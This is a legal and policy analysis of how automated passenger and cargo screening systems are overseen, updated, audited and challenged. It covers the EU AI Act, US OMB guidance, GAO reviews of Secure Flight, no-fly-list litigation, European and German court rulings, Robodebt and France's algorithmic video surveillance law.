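Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions and disregard its output. An update can make their knowledge of the system out of date. An officer who has learned that a program gives too much weight to one-way tickets may keep discounting them after engineers fix the fault. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border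 work where it would be disproportionate.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. For example, if officers search only the passengers whom a program flags, they will find drugs only on those passengers. If the program then learns from those searches, the results will reinforce its existing criteria and include none of the couriers it missed. A supplier who retrains a model every three months on such search records could create the same feedback loop, but it is less clear that this model "continues to learn" in the sense of the article. Searching some passengers at random would help in either case, because the results would include people the program had not chosen.

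Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". CERRE defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Under the same recital, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count if the provider defined them beforehand and assessed them in the first assessment.

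CERRE uses an example about recruitment software to show how uncertain it is which changes count as substantial. In one version, an employer retrains the program each year on recent applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy across demographic groups. In another, the employer lowers the cut-off score through a settings menu, which changes who gets an interview but not the code or training data. In a third, the supplier replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes considerably. Any of these changes might be substantial, depending on what the first assessment anticipated. An agency would face the same question if it retrained a passenger-risk model, moved its threshold or installed a supplier's update.

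In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a new assessment. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not, like those that EU regulators use for medical software. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from predictable rules, gave support or input for the series the paper belongs to. But CERRE also points out that providers could exploit their freedom to choose how broadly to define the first assessment, because the more changes they declare in advance, the fewer will need a new assessment later.

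According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, third-party assessment currently concerns only biometric systems among those listed in Annex III. The provider of a passenger-risk model therefore carries out its own assessment and repeats it after a substantial modification. If a border agency substantially modifies a system it has bought, the agency becomes the provider and takes over this task. The original supplier must then normally share its documentation and known failure modes, and give the agency access for testing.

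Of these provisions, only Article 72 requires monitoring that would detect a fixed model's decline as traffic changes. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. However, law enforcement authorities do not have to hand over sensitive operational data, so a commercial provider may never learn how often officers found its flags to be wrong. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, including a template. The template will be voluntary because the 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

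### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU postponed most of these duties shortly before they were due to start. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amending regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, without changing the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The reassessment and monitoring duties depend on that classification, so in practice they start on the same dates.

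The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. AI in the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, must comply by the end of 2030 if it was in service before August 2027.

This gives a border agency a reason to leave an old model alone. If the agency redesigned the model in 2028 to reduce false positives, it would have to meet the Act's requirements at once, but if it left the model unchanged, it would have two more years to comply. Lawmakers probably accepted this to spare agencies from reassessing everything at the same time. Ordinary retraining may not count as a change of design. If it doesn't, an agency could retrain a model and make it considerably worse without triggering the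 Act's requirements.

### Federal policy in the United States

No American statute sets comparable rules for screening software. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, comes closest. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test the system and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor for changes in the system, its data and the setting where staff use it, so the memorandum covers a model that stays the same while the traffic it screens changes, as well as a retrained one. Agencies must also train operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system.

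An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must send each waiver to the budget office and reconsider it every year. For TSA, the officer works for DHS, so the department that wants to run the system also decides whether to waive its safeguards. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

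DHS's main public report under the memorandum is its yearly inventory of AI uses. The inventory can show that TSA uses a face-matching tool and whether the department considers it high-impact. It is much less useful for learning whether, between reports, a supplier replaced the model or TSA temporarily changed the threshold.

The memorandum does not require an outside body to approve a new version. It also applies only if the output is a principal basis for a significant decision, so an agency can argue that a score used only to refer a file to an analyst is not covered.

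### Secure Flight after its launch

Secure Flight provides the best public record of an American agency monitoring its own screening software. During its 2009 audit of the programme's ten conditions, GAO recommended that TSA periodically check how accurately the system matched passengers with the watchlist and use the results to decide whether to change its settings. TSA began producing daily reports on match rates and false positives. It also set up a working group that met every two weeks and a Match Review Board of managers that met monthly and could recommend changes. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

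GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) then found that this was not enough. The board had held 51 meetings between March 2010 and August 2013, but TSA still had no measure of the extent of the system's matching errors. It also lacked timely and reliable information on all the errors it knew about, and had to compile a list of missed passengers when GAO asked for one. GAO recommended, and DHS agreed, that TSA should measure performance against all the programme's goals and systematically record the number and causes of matching errors.

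False positives are easier to count than missed matches because analysts review possible matches and record the ones they reject. A listed person whom the software misses receives an ordinary boarding pass, and TSA may never find out. An agency that reports only the errors its staff see can therefore lower its published error rate by requiring a closer match, while missing more listed people.

Secure Flight had also changed since Congress's conditions were met. In 2010, after a passenger tried to blow up a flight to Detroit, TSA began using risk-based criteria to select people who might not be in the watchlist database. In 2011 it began checking passengers against more identities from that database. It also started scoring passengers based on travel data to identify those who could receive lighter PreCheck screening on a particular flight.

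Secure Flight made no predictions when GAO audited it in 2009, but two years later it was predicting which passengers were safe. If it wrongly scores someone as safe, that person gets lighter screening than they should, which endangers the other passengers. Congress had tied GAO's review to the system's launch. Once GAO found all ten conditions generally achieved, nothing in them required TSA to seek another review when it gave the system a new purpose. The EU's definition of a substantial modification would cover such a change if the provider had not planned it.

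GAO also found, from TSA data covering May 2012 to February 2014, that checkpoint staff had made errors in carrying out Secure Flight's instructions. TSA had no process for systematically finding the causes. Testing the matching software alone would not have revealed these errors.

### Approving changes in advance

Under American medical device law, regulators can control updates without repeating the whole approval. Since December 2022, a federal statute has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model and test each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can release an update under the plan, without a new application, only if the update is within the plan's scope and passes its tests.

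The EU's exception for planned changes works like the FDA's, except that the FDA itself reviews the plan. Under the EU rules, a border agency or supplier that assesses its own passenger-risk model would be approving its own plan. In either system, a plan that allowed "retraining to improve performance" would permit almost any change. A reviewer could check compliance if the plan instead set maximum rates for misses and for false alarms.

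Screening agencies would have more trouble checking the results than hospitals would. A hospital often learns later whether a patient had the disease, but an airport rarely learns whether a bag it cleared contained a bomb. The plan would have to rely on test items, and a supplier who knew those items could train the software to recognize them and little else. To prevent this, the agency should keep some of the items secret from the supplier and replace them regularly.

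Attackers also adapt in ways that diseases mostly do not. A plan approved in January cannot list an explosive that first appears in June. A screening agency would need a faster route for urgent updates, perhaps one that allows a new version into service after a short test and requires the full test by a fixed date. Until then, the agency could have people check more of the bags that the new version clears.

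### A retrained cargo model

In a hypothetical example, an agency assesses 1,000,000 shipments a year, and its analysts can spend 2,000 hours on the ones its model flags. The supplier retrains the model, and the agency tests both versions on the same 200 simulated threats.

| Invented example | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Test threats flagged, out of 200 | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
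| Harmless shipments flagged in a year | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to review each flag | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |

The supplier could fairly call this an improvement, since the new model misses half as many threats. But it also halves the time analysts have for each review. Suppose analysts with 24 minutes recognize 90% of the real threats among the flags. Together with the old model, they stop 72% of threats (80% × 90%). With the new model, they would have to recognize at least 80% of flagged threats in 12 minutes to match that. If they recognized only 70%, the share stopped would fall to 63% (90% × 70%).

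None of the regimes above clearly covers this model. The table shows what each would require if it did.

| Regime | Notice to an outside body | Retesting | Fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive | No | In effect, because the unit must review its criteria and try to reduce false positives | No, but a person must control the change |
| French ruling | No | Only as part of the authority's own validation | No, but the authority must validate the new version |
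| EU AI Act | No general duty for an ordinary update | Yes, if the change may affect compliance | Yes, if the change is substantial and unplanned, though usually by the provider itself |
| M-25-21 | No | Yes, through monitoring | No |
| FDA-style plan with a limit on false alarms | Yes, through a new application | Yes, under the plan | Yes, if the update exceeds the limit |

Under the AI Act, better detection would not excuse the extra false alarms, because any unplanned change that affects compliance counts as a substantial modification. A provider could still argue that the system complies as well as before because the Act sets no numerical limit on false alarms. An FDA-style plan that included such a limit would weaken this argument. In Canada, the Treasury Board directive does apply to cargo targeting. It requires a department to update its impact assessment when a system's functionality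 or scope changes, but a change in error rates alone may not count as such a change.

The agency should also compare the two models at the same workload. It can raise the new model's threshold until it flags only 5,000 harmless shipments a year, then count the test threats it still catches. If it catches more than 160, the retraining has produced a better model, and the analysts keep their 24 minutes. If it catches 160 or fewer, the old model does at least as well at that workload, and the supplier's improvement came from flagging more shipments.

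## What can an affected person learn and contest?

Testing can show how often a system makes mistakes, but not whether it made one about a particular traveller. To contest a result, the traveller needs to know what the agency believes and have a chance to answer it. But the agency has a good reason to keep its criteria secret, because people can avoid a rule they know. If smugglers learn that software picks out passengers who pay cash for one-way tickets, they will buy return tickets by card.

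Some facts need more secrecy than others. Confirming that a man is on the No Fly List reveals little if an airline has already refused to carry him, but naming the informant behind the listing could get someone killed. With extra screening, even a traveller's status can be useful to an attacker. The Fourth Circuit's *Anas Elhady v. Charles Kable, IV* (2021) describes the government's argument that a terrorist group could send through the airport the members it knew were not on the watchlist.

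That argument is weaker for people who fly often. A single "SSSS" mark does not show why TSA selected someone, as the Fifth Circuit (2024) noted in Kovac, but repeated marks reveal more. If TSA picked one passenger in 20 at random, it would pick the same person on five flights in a row only about once in 3.2 million times, so someone who is searched on every trip can rule out chance. The traveller still cannot find out which list or rule is responsible, or whether it is wrong.

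### The redress programme

Congress has ordered redress more than once. Section 44903(j)(2)(G) of title 49 requires a "timely and fair process" for people identified as a threat to appeal to TSA and correct erroneous information. Section 44926, *Appeal and redress process for passengers wrongly delayed or prohibited from boarding*, dates from 2007 and extends the duty to the whole Department of Homeland Security. It covers anyone who believes the department delayed them or kept them off an aircraft after wrongly identifying them as a threat. The department must also keep a record of misidentified passengers to prevent repeated delays. Neither section sets a deadline or requires the department to give reasons.

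These duties work better for a traveller who shares a name with a suspect than for one selected by a risk rule, because a rule can select the wrong person using correct data. Suppose a nurse who works on call for a hospital abroad often buys a one-way ticket the day before she flies, and a rule selects that pattern. The mistake is in treating the pattern as a sign of risk in her case, and TSA has no erroneous information to correct because her name, ticket and route are all accurate.

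DHS carries out both duties through its Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which TSA runs. According to the Fourth Circuit, the programme received about 15,000 completed inquiries a year, and 98% had no connection to anyone in the watchlist database, which leaves about 300 a year that did. Besides cases of mistaken identity, the 98% probably included inquiries from people whom TSA had selected at random or by a risk rule, because neither kind of selection requires a watchlist record.

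A citizen or permanent resident on the No Fly List can learn much more than other travellers. The 2026 ruling in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, reproduced on FindLaw, describes the stages. TSA first asks the Threat Screening Center (formerly the Terrorist Screening Center) whether the person is on the list, then tells the person the answer. A listed person can ask for an unclassified summary of the evidence and respond to it. The center reviews the response and either removes the person from the list or recommends keeping the listing to TSA's administrator, who then decides.

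| | Citizen or permanent resident on the No Fly List | Traveller selected for extra screening |
|---|---|---|
| Status | DHS confirms it | DHS neither confirms nor denies a listing |
| Reasons | An unclassified summary on request, which may leave out secret material | None |
| Chance to respond | In writing, after reading the summary | In the inquiry itself, without knowing the reasons |
| Who can end the treatment | TSA's administrator or the Threat Screening Center | The center for a watchlist entry, TSA for its own risk rules |

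### People who cannot fly

DHS gives listed citizens this information because of a lawsuit, Latif v. Holder. At the time, DHS would not confirm that a person was on the No Fly List. Thirteen travellers who could not board flights asked a federal court in Oregon for notice that they were on the list, the reasons and a hearing. One of them, Stephen Persaud, had spent five days on a boat and four on a train to get home from the Virgin Islands to California for the birth of his second child.

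In the *Opinion and Order* (2014), the judge weighed the travellers' interest in flying, the risk of error under the existing procedure and the government's interest in security. The court found the redress programme "wholly ineffective". The reasonable-suspicion standard for listing someone was low, and a person who did not know the accusation could not correct even a simple mistake. The judge cited the case of Rahinah Ibrahim, whom the government had put on the No Fly List through human error in 2004. It removed her soon afterwards but did not discover the error until 2013.

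The court ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and why, in enough detail for them to respond. It left the method to the government but suggested an unclassified summary or disclosure to a lawyer with security clearance. The government could withhold reasons in a particular case if disclosure would create an undue risk, but a court had to be able to review that decision. DHS adopted the unclassified summary and revised the programme in 2015.

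The judge in Latif distinguished a complete and indefinite ban on flying from extra screening, so the decision is of little use to someone whom a risk rule selects for a search. If TSA used a rule to keep a person off every flight, that person would have nearly the same case as the Latif plaintiffs, because the harm would be the same whether an analyst or a program had picked them out. Someone kept off one flight because of an unusual itinerary would find the decision harder to challenge.

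Saad bin Khalid's case shows what the revised procedure provides. Khalid, a U.S. citizen, could not board a flight from Pakistan in 2019. His unclassified summary referred to his association with "a known terrorist organization" and his candour in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. The summary, as the court quotes it, does not name the organization. Khalid could deny the association, but he could hardly give an innocent explanation for a contact the government had not identified.

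Khalid asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn his listing and let him see the sealed part of the record. The court refused both requests in April 2026 (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The judges read the sealed material without Khalid or his lawyers and found that it supported the listing. They also held that the redress programme gave him constitutionally adequate process, partly because he could travel by other means. The judge in Latif had rejected that reasoning for international journeys, and it is hard to apply to a man living in Pakistan with family in the United States.

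A summary can still help. In an earlier case mentioned in the FindLaw text, the government told a man named Tarhuni that it was concerned about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government removed him from the list after considering his response and other information. The outcomes of the two cases may have differed because the government told Tarhuni about a concern he could answer, although the secret evidence may also have been stronger in one case than in the other.

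On the same day, the D.C. Circuit rejected Khalid's separate challenge to his place on the wider terrorist watchlist. In *Saad Bin Khalid v. Todd Blanche* (2026), two of the three judges held that a district court could not order his removal from the watchlist while TSA's order kept him on the No Fly List. Removing him from the watchlist would automatically remove him from the No Fly List, and only an appeals court may set aside TSA's order. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, arguing that this left no court able to review the watchlist entry for the time being, and that TSA had never claimed to check the entry independently.

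The rulings would be of very little help to a traveller selected by a risk rule. An overlap between two agencies blocked Khalid's second case, but that problem would not arise if TSA had written the rule and could withdraw it. Even then, a court that followed the first ruling could let TSA defend the rule with evidence the traveller never saw.

Removing a person from a watchlist during a lawsuit also does not necessarily end the case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), Yonas Fikre, a U.S. citizen, sought a ruling that the government had unlawfully put him on the No Fly List and an order preventing it from doing so again. The government removed him while the case was pending and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. It promised not to relist him based on "currently available information". The Court unanimously held that this promise was not enough to end the case.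 Howe (2024), in *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*, explains that the government had a "formidable burden" to show it would not repeat the conduct.

The justices did not decide whether the listing had been lawful. Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling to other people. Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre* reports that in August 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived a former airman's claim about a past No Fly listing. The principle should also apply to risk rules, so if a traveller sued over a rule and TSA then withdrew it, TSA would have to show that it could not reasonably be expected to bring the rule back. The traveller would first need evidence that the rule had selected them, which DHS will not provide.

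### People whom screeners keep searching

In Elhady v. Kable, 23 people who believed they were on the watchlist sought notice of their status and a real chance to rebut the reasons. A district judge agreed that the Constitution required better procedures. The Fourth Circuit reversed in 2021, holding that extra screening had not deprived the plaintiffs of liberty. Most of their airport delays lasted an hour or less, and they could still fly or travel by other means.

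That reasoning depends on how small the burden is, so it would apply at least as strongly to someone selected by a risk rule. If a search takes away no protected liberty, the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not require notice or reasons, however poor the rule. The court still allowed people to challenge an individual search as unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Such a challenge would help a traveller whom officers handcuffed for hours more than the nurse, who is searched briefly on every trip.

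*Elhady Reversed*, an essay on the George Washington Law Review's website, argues that courts routinely defer to the government's interest in secrecy and leave watchlist plaintiffs without a remedy. The Fourth Circuit expressed such deference, but only after finding no protected interest. Less deference would therefore not have changed the result unless the judges had also taken the repeated delays more seriously.

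Secrecy can also prevent a court from reaching the merits of a case. Jump, Glover and Elhosary (2024), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of the Jibrils, a family of seven who wanted to challenge the redress programme. Lower courts had held that the family could not show a sufficient risk of future harm. According to the family's petition, the Jibrils still did not know the facts behind that conclusion. People normally have to prove that a practice affects them before a court will examine it, which is difficult when the relevant facts are secret.

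Since 2016, screeners had repeatedly searched Halil Demir, who runs an international aid organization. Five redress inquiries had not confirmed whether he was on a watchlist. A hacker then obtained copies of the Selectee List from an airline, and Demir said his name was on it. He sued to get off the watchlist and to make the redress programme give people information they could contest.

In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, decided only which court should hear each of Halil Demir's claims. According to FindLaw's *Halil Demir v. Markwayne Mullin*, his claims about the watchlist and Selectee List go to a district court because the Threat Screening Center controls both lists. His challenge to the redress programme must start in a court of appeals because TSA runs it. In a separate opinion, a judge doubted that this arrangement is efficient, since district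 courts are better equipped to gather evidence and the appeals court might have little to review beyond the form letters.

Someone selected by a TSA risk rule would probably have to take the whole case to an appeals court. This would avoid splitting the case in two, but make it harder to question the people who wrote the rule or test how well the rule works.

### A claim about "bad algorithms"

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a challenge in *Aly Abdellatif v. DHS* (2024). Aly Abdellatif, an Egyptian citizen, and his American wife said that officers searched them and their children whenever they flew through American airspace or crossed the border. They blamed the Selectee List and TSA's risk-rule programmes, including Quiet Skies, which they said relied on "erroneous information and bad algorithms". They asked the court to make TSA review the algorithms and to let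 them see and correct the data.

The court could consider the claims about the risk rules because TSA alone controlled those programmes. This is an advantage over a watchlist claim, where the Threat Screening Center makes the final decision. The family's main argument was that the redress programme only sorted out confused identities and never corrected substantive errors. TSA answered with sworn statements that it did correct them, and that its analysts checked whether each applicant was "an appropriate match" to a risk-rule list. The judges accepted this after reading secret records of how TSA had handled Abdellatif's inquiry.

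The court therefore reviewed the procedure but did not decide whether the rules were sound. An analyst could confirm that the nurse was an appropriate match, because she does buy one-way tickets the day before she flies. The court did not have to decide whether the Constitution required more, since the family had not argued that the procedure would be inadequate even if TSA followed it.

The family's Fourth Amendment claim failed too. The court held that the kind of screening TSA described, which usually lasts 10 to 15 minutes, was reasonable even without suspicion of the individual passenger. It limited this conclusion to the general account the family had given, so a more detailed claim about a long detention could still succeed. But if TSA needs no suspicion to search a passenger, the passenger cannot win a Fourth Amendment case by showing that a rule gave TSA weak grounds for suspicion.

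### What a European court must be able to see

In Ligue des droits humains, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must make sure a passenger can understand how the risk criteria and the program applying them work, well enough to decide whether to sue, for example because the criteria discriminate. The authorities need not show the passenger the criteria or the program before a case reaches court.

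If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where this would threaten state security. A European judge may therefore withhold the rule from the nurse, but must do more than check that an analyst reviewed her file, which is where the American judges stopped in Abdellatif. The judge must be able to ask whether buying a late one-way ticket was a lawful reason to select her.

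A passenger who never learns of a match cannot use these rights. In its 2017 opinion on a draft passenger data agreement with Canada, the Court required authorities that used a passenger's data after arrival to notify that passenger individually, once notification would no longer jeopardize an investigation. It accepted general public information as sufficient notice of the automated checks before arrival. A passenger searched on landing may therefore know that software assesses everyone without knowing that it selected them for the search.

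In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court set out what a useful explanation contains. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. When she asked the credit agency how it had assessed her, it cited trade secrets.

The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency could not simply give her a complex formula, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh her interest in access against the agency's interest in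 secrecy. National law could not automatically deny access whenever trade secrets were involved.

A similar explanation could tell the nurse that the software would not have selected her if she had bought the ticket a week earlier. This would be clear and useful to her, but it would help a smuggler just as much. The ruling also does not apply directly to police screening, because separate EU data protection rules cover the police. Those rules give people no equivalent right to learn the logic of an automated decision, and they allow wider restrictions on access. The ruling's lasting value for security cases is its procedure for disputed secrets, which prevents the agency from being the only judge of its own claim to secrecy.

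### Keeping only part of the file secret

Legislatures and courts have several ways to test secret evidence without publishing it, and each one is better at finding some errors than others.

| Device | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the full file | Missing evidence, or a decision that contradicts the file | The person cannot supply an innocent explanation |
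| A security-cleared advocate argues against the government | Weak inferences and missing disclosure | The advocate usually cannot discuss the secrets with the person |
| The person receives an unclassified summary | Mistakes only that person can recognize | The summary may be too vague to answer |
| An independent body audits the rule | Errors and discrimination across everyone selected | It does not decide the person's own case |

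Canada's no-fly appeals have combined the first three. Under the Secure Air Travel Act, the public safety minister can list someone on reasonable grounds to suspect that they will threaten transport security or fly somewhere to commit a terrorism offence. A person refused boarding can ask the minister to remove them from the list. The minister has 120 days to answer and can extend that period in some cases. If the minister does not answer in time, the law treats the silence as a decision to remove the person, a protection against delay that American travellers do not have.

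If the minister refuses, the person can appeal to the Federal Court. The judge can hear secret evidence without the person or their lawyer, but must provide a summary that leaves them reasonably informed of the minister's case. The judge may also rely on evidence that the summary leaves out. When Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai appealed, the judge appointed independent lawyers to see the government's secret evidence and challenge it in closed hearings. No one did this in Khalid's case. The court dismissed Brar's and Dulai's appeals in 2022, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the procedure in 2024.

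British courts use similar lawyers, called special advocates. In 2009, in a case about control orders on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that an advocate was not enough if the suspect knew too little about the allegations to give useful instructions. An advocate can notice that a report depends on a single source, but needs the suspect's help to learn that the suspicious man in a photograph is the suspect's cousin. An advocate and a summary therefore work best together. Providing both would cost money, but the number of cases is manageable if only about 300 American inquiries a year concern people on the watchlist, and fewer concern the No Fly List.

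This arrangement would be excessive for a ten-minute search, and a summary would be hard to write when the search was based on a risk rule. The nurse could not respond to "Your travel matched a pattern," but smugglers could use a description of the pattern to avoid it. An auditor could help more because it can look at everyone the rule selects. It might find that most of them are medical staff and that searching them has never found anything, which nobody could learn from a single redress file.

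In Europe, the Court of Justice expects data protection authorities to check whether passenger screening is lawful, including whether it discriminates. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has examined risk rules in a similar way, but it can only make recommendations. An audit would help a traveller more if the judge hearing the case could read it. The judge would then know how often the screening rule found anything and whom it burdened, and the traveller could challenge the rule without learning exactly what it looks for.

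## What should the statute say?

A traveller can insist on an audit, a summary of reasons or a test of new software only if a legal text requires the agency to provide it. Whoever writes that text has to decide how detailed to make it. If a statute says only that an agency may use "appropriate technology", officials make all the important decisions, but if it lists every model and threshold, it must be amended each time a supplier releases an update.

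### How precise the law must be

South Wales Police used a system called AFR Locate to scan the faces of people passing a camera and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, who was near the cameras in December 2017 and March 2018, argued that the police had interfered with his private life. The European Convention on Human Rights allows such interference only "in accordance with the law". In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had not met this condition.

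The police could cite their common law power to gather information, the Data Protection Act, a national code on surveillance cameras and their own policies, but none of these settled whom officers could put on the watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One police document allowed the watchlist to include wanted people, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges thought the last category could cover anyone who interested the police.

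The judges did not ask for a new statute. They held that a police force's own policies can count as law if the force publishes them and they limit officers' discretion enough. They accepted in principle that more intrusive measures need more precise rules, but they also accepted much of the reasoning of the lower court, which had said legislation need not fix the software's sensitivity settings. They thought a trial needs a legal basis as much as a permanent system does. According to SCL's *South Wales Police use of facial recognition technology was proportionate* (2020), the court did not find the police's use of the system excessive.

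The police lost on two other points, as Tomlinson (2020) notes. Their data protection assessment was inadequate, and they had breached their statutory duty to consider equality by not checking whether the software made more mistakes with women or members of ethnic minorities. The manufacturer kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the police of their duty to check.

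Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further on 16 February 2023. The laws of Hesse and Hamburg let police link previously separate databases and search across all of them, according to JURIST's *German constitutional court declares police use of automated data analysis unconstitutional* (2023). The court held in *Automated data analysis* (2023) that, even though the police already held the data, the analysis is itself an interference with the rights of everyone whose data the software uses.

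*Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), by Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), explains that the seriousness of that interference depends mainly on the kind and amount of data and on the method the law allows. A legislature can therefore permit far-reaching analysis only where the police face what DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) translates as an "identifiable danger", or it can let police use the software earlier if it narrows the data and the methods. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg neither required such a danger nor narrowed the data and methods.

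Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a legislature may leave technical and organizational details to the administration. But the legislature must set the essential limits on data and methods itself and ensure that the administration publishes the general criteria it adds. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and gave Hesse until 30 September to amend its own, according to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*.

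Both courts want the limits written down before the software is used, but the British court would let the police write them. The German approach is safer for passenger screening. The software screens millions of people without linking any of them to an identifiable danger, so under the German court's reasoning, only narrow limits on data and methods could justify it. An agency that writes its own limits can also relax them when they become inconvenient. But the German case concerned police databases, and a court might be more lenient about borders, where travellers expect checks.

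### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had legal power to recover overpaid benefits. From 2016, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it automated much of this work. It took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and treated a mismatch with the benefit records as a sign of debt. But the law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they actually earned nothing.

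Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of the Australian parliament, puts the number of people wrongly assessed as owing money at 450,000 or more. A royal commission found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. A clause allowing the agency to use computers would not have made it lawful, because an official who averaged the income by hand would have broken the same rule. The same problem could arise in screening. If a statute lets officers detain people on reasonable suspicion, and an agency detains everyone who scores above 80, a clause authorizing the scoring software does not make a score of 81 amount to reasonable suspicion.

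The commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations outright or in principle (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). It then consulted the public and received more than 40 submissions (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026 it was still promising to develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

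Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, which would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own safeguards. Legislators were dealing with automation one programme at a time. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes a disability bill that would allow more automation and an aged care bill, passed only by the upper house, under which an assessment tool would have to "support, not replace" professional judgement.

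The office that drafts the federal government's bills now tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation (OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026)). This should prevent new disputes like *Pintarich*, but the guidance does not require the same authority for software that only advises an official.

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will also require agencies and companies to describe some automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must list the kinds of information and decisions involved. In June the privacy regulator was still preparing guidance, according to LSJ. The duty's main strength is that it covers decision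 support, but passengers will not learn from a general statement on a website why an officer stopped them.

### France's law on algorithmic video surveillance

France wrote a much more detailed law before the 2024 Paris Olympics. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, printed in the Journal officiel de la République française, let authorities experiment until 31 March 2025 with running software on video from security cameras and drones. They could use the software only to protect sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people.

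The software could look only for the eight kinds of event that the government had listed in a decree, including abandoned objects, fires and dangerous crowding. Parliament banned face recognition, any use of biometric data and any automated link with other personal data. The software could only produce alerts, and an alert could not by itself justify a decision about an individual. The system had to remain under human control at all times.

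Before use, the software had to pass a test in conditions like those of the planned deployment, and an authority had to publish a certificate that the software met the law's requirements. The prefect, the state's local representative, then had to authorize each deployment in a published decision that gave reasons.

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, reviewed the law in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023). Like its German counterpart, it recognized that analysis can intrude even when the cameras stay the same, because software extracts far more information from the images. It upheld article 10, but where the text said that a prefect "may" end an authorization when the conditions for it no longer exist, the court read "may" as "must". A statute meant to limit an agency should therefore use "must" for such duties.

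Parliament extended the experiment beyond its original expiry date. It first tried to do so through a law on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel ruled in April 2025 that the extension was unrelated to the original bill, according to the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). A law on the 2030 Winter Olympics then prolonged the experiment to the end of 2027. In June 2026 an Assembly committee deleted a further extension, as K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) had proposed in *Amendement n°CL513*, but the government had the extension restored. The text that deputies considered the following month both broadened and prolonged the experiment (Assemblée nationale, *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026*, 2026).

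| | Law of 2023 | Text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |
| Places | Sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk, and the transport serving them | Also other events at particular risk, and public buildings and places on a minister's list |
| Longest authorization | One month, renewable | One month for events, three for places facing an exceptional risk (both renewable), and as long as the camera permit for places at permanent risk |
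| Who receives the alerts | Named police, fire and transport security services | "The competent security services" |
| Face recognition | Banned | Banned |

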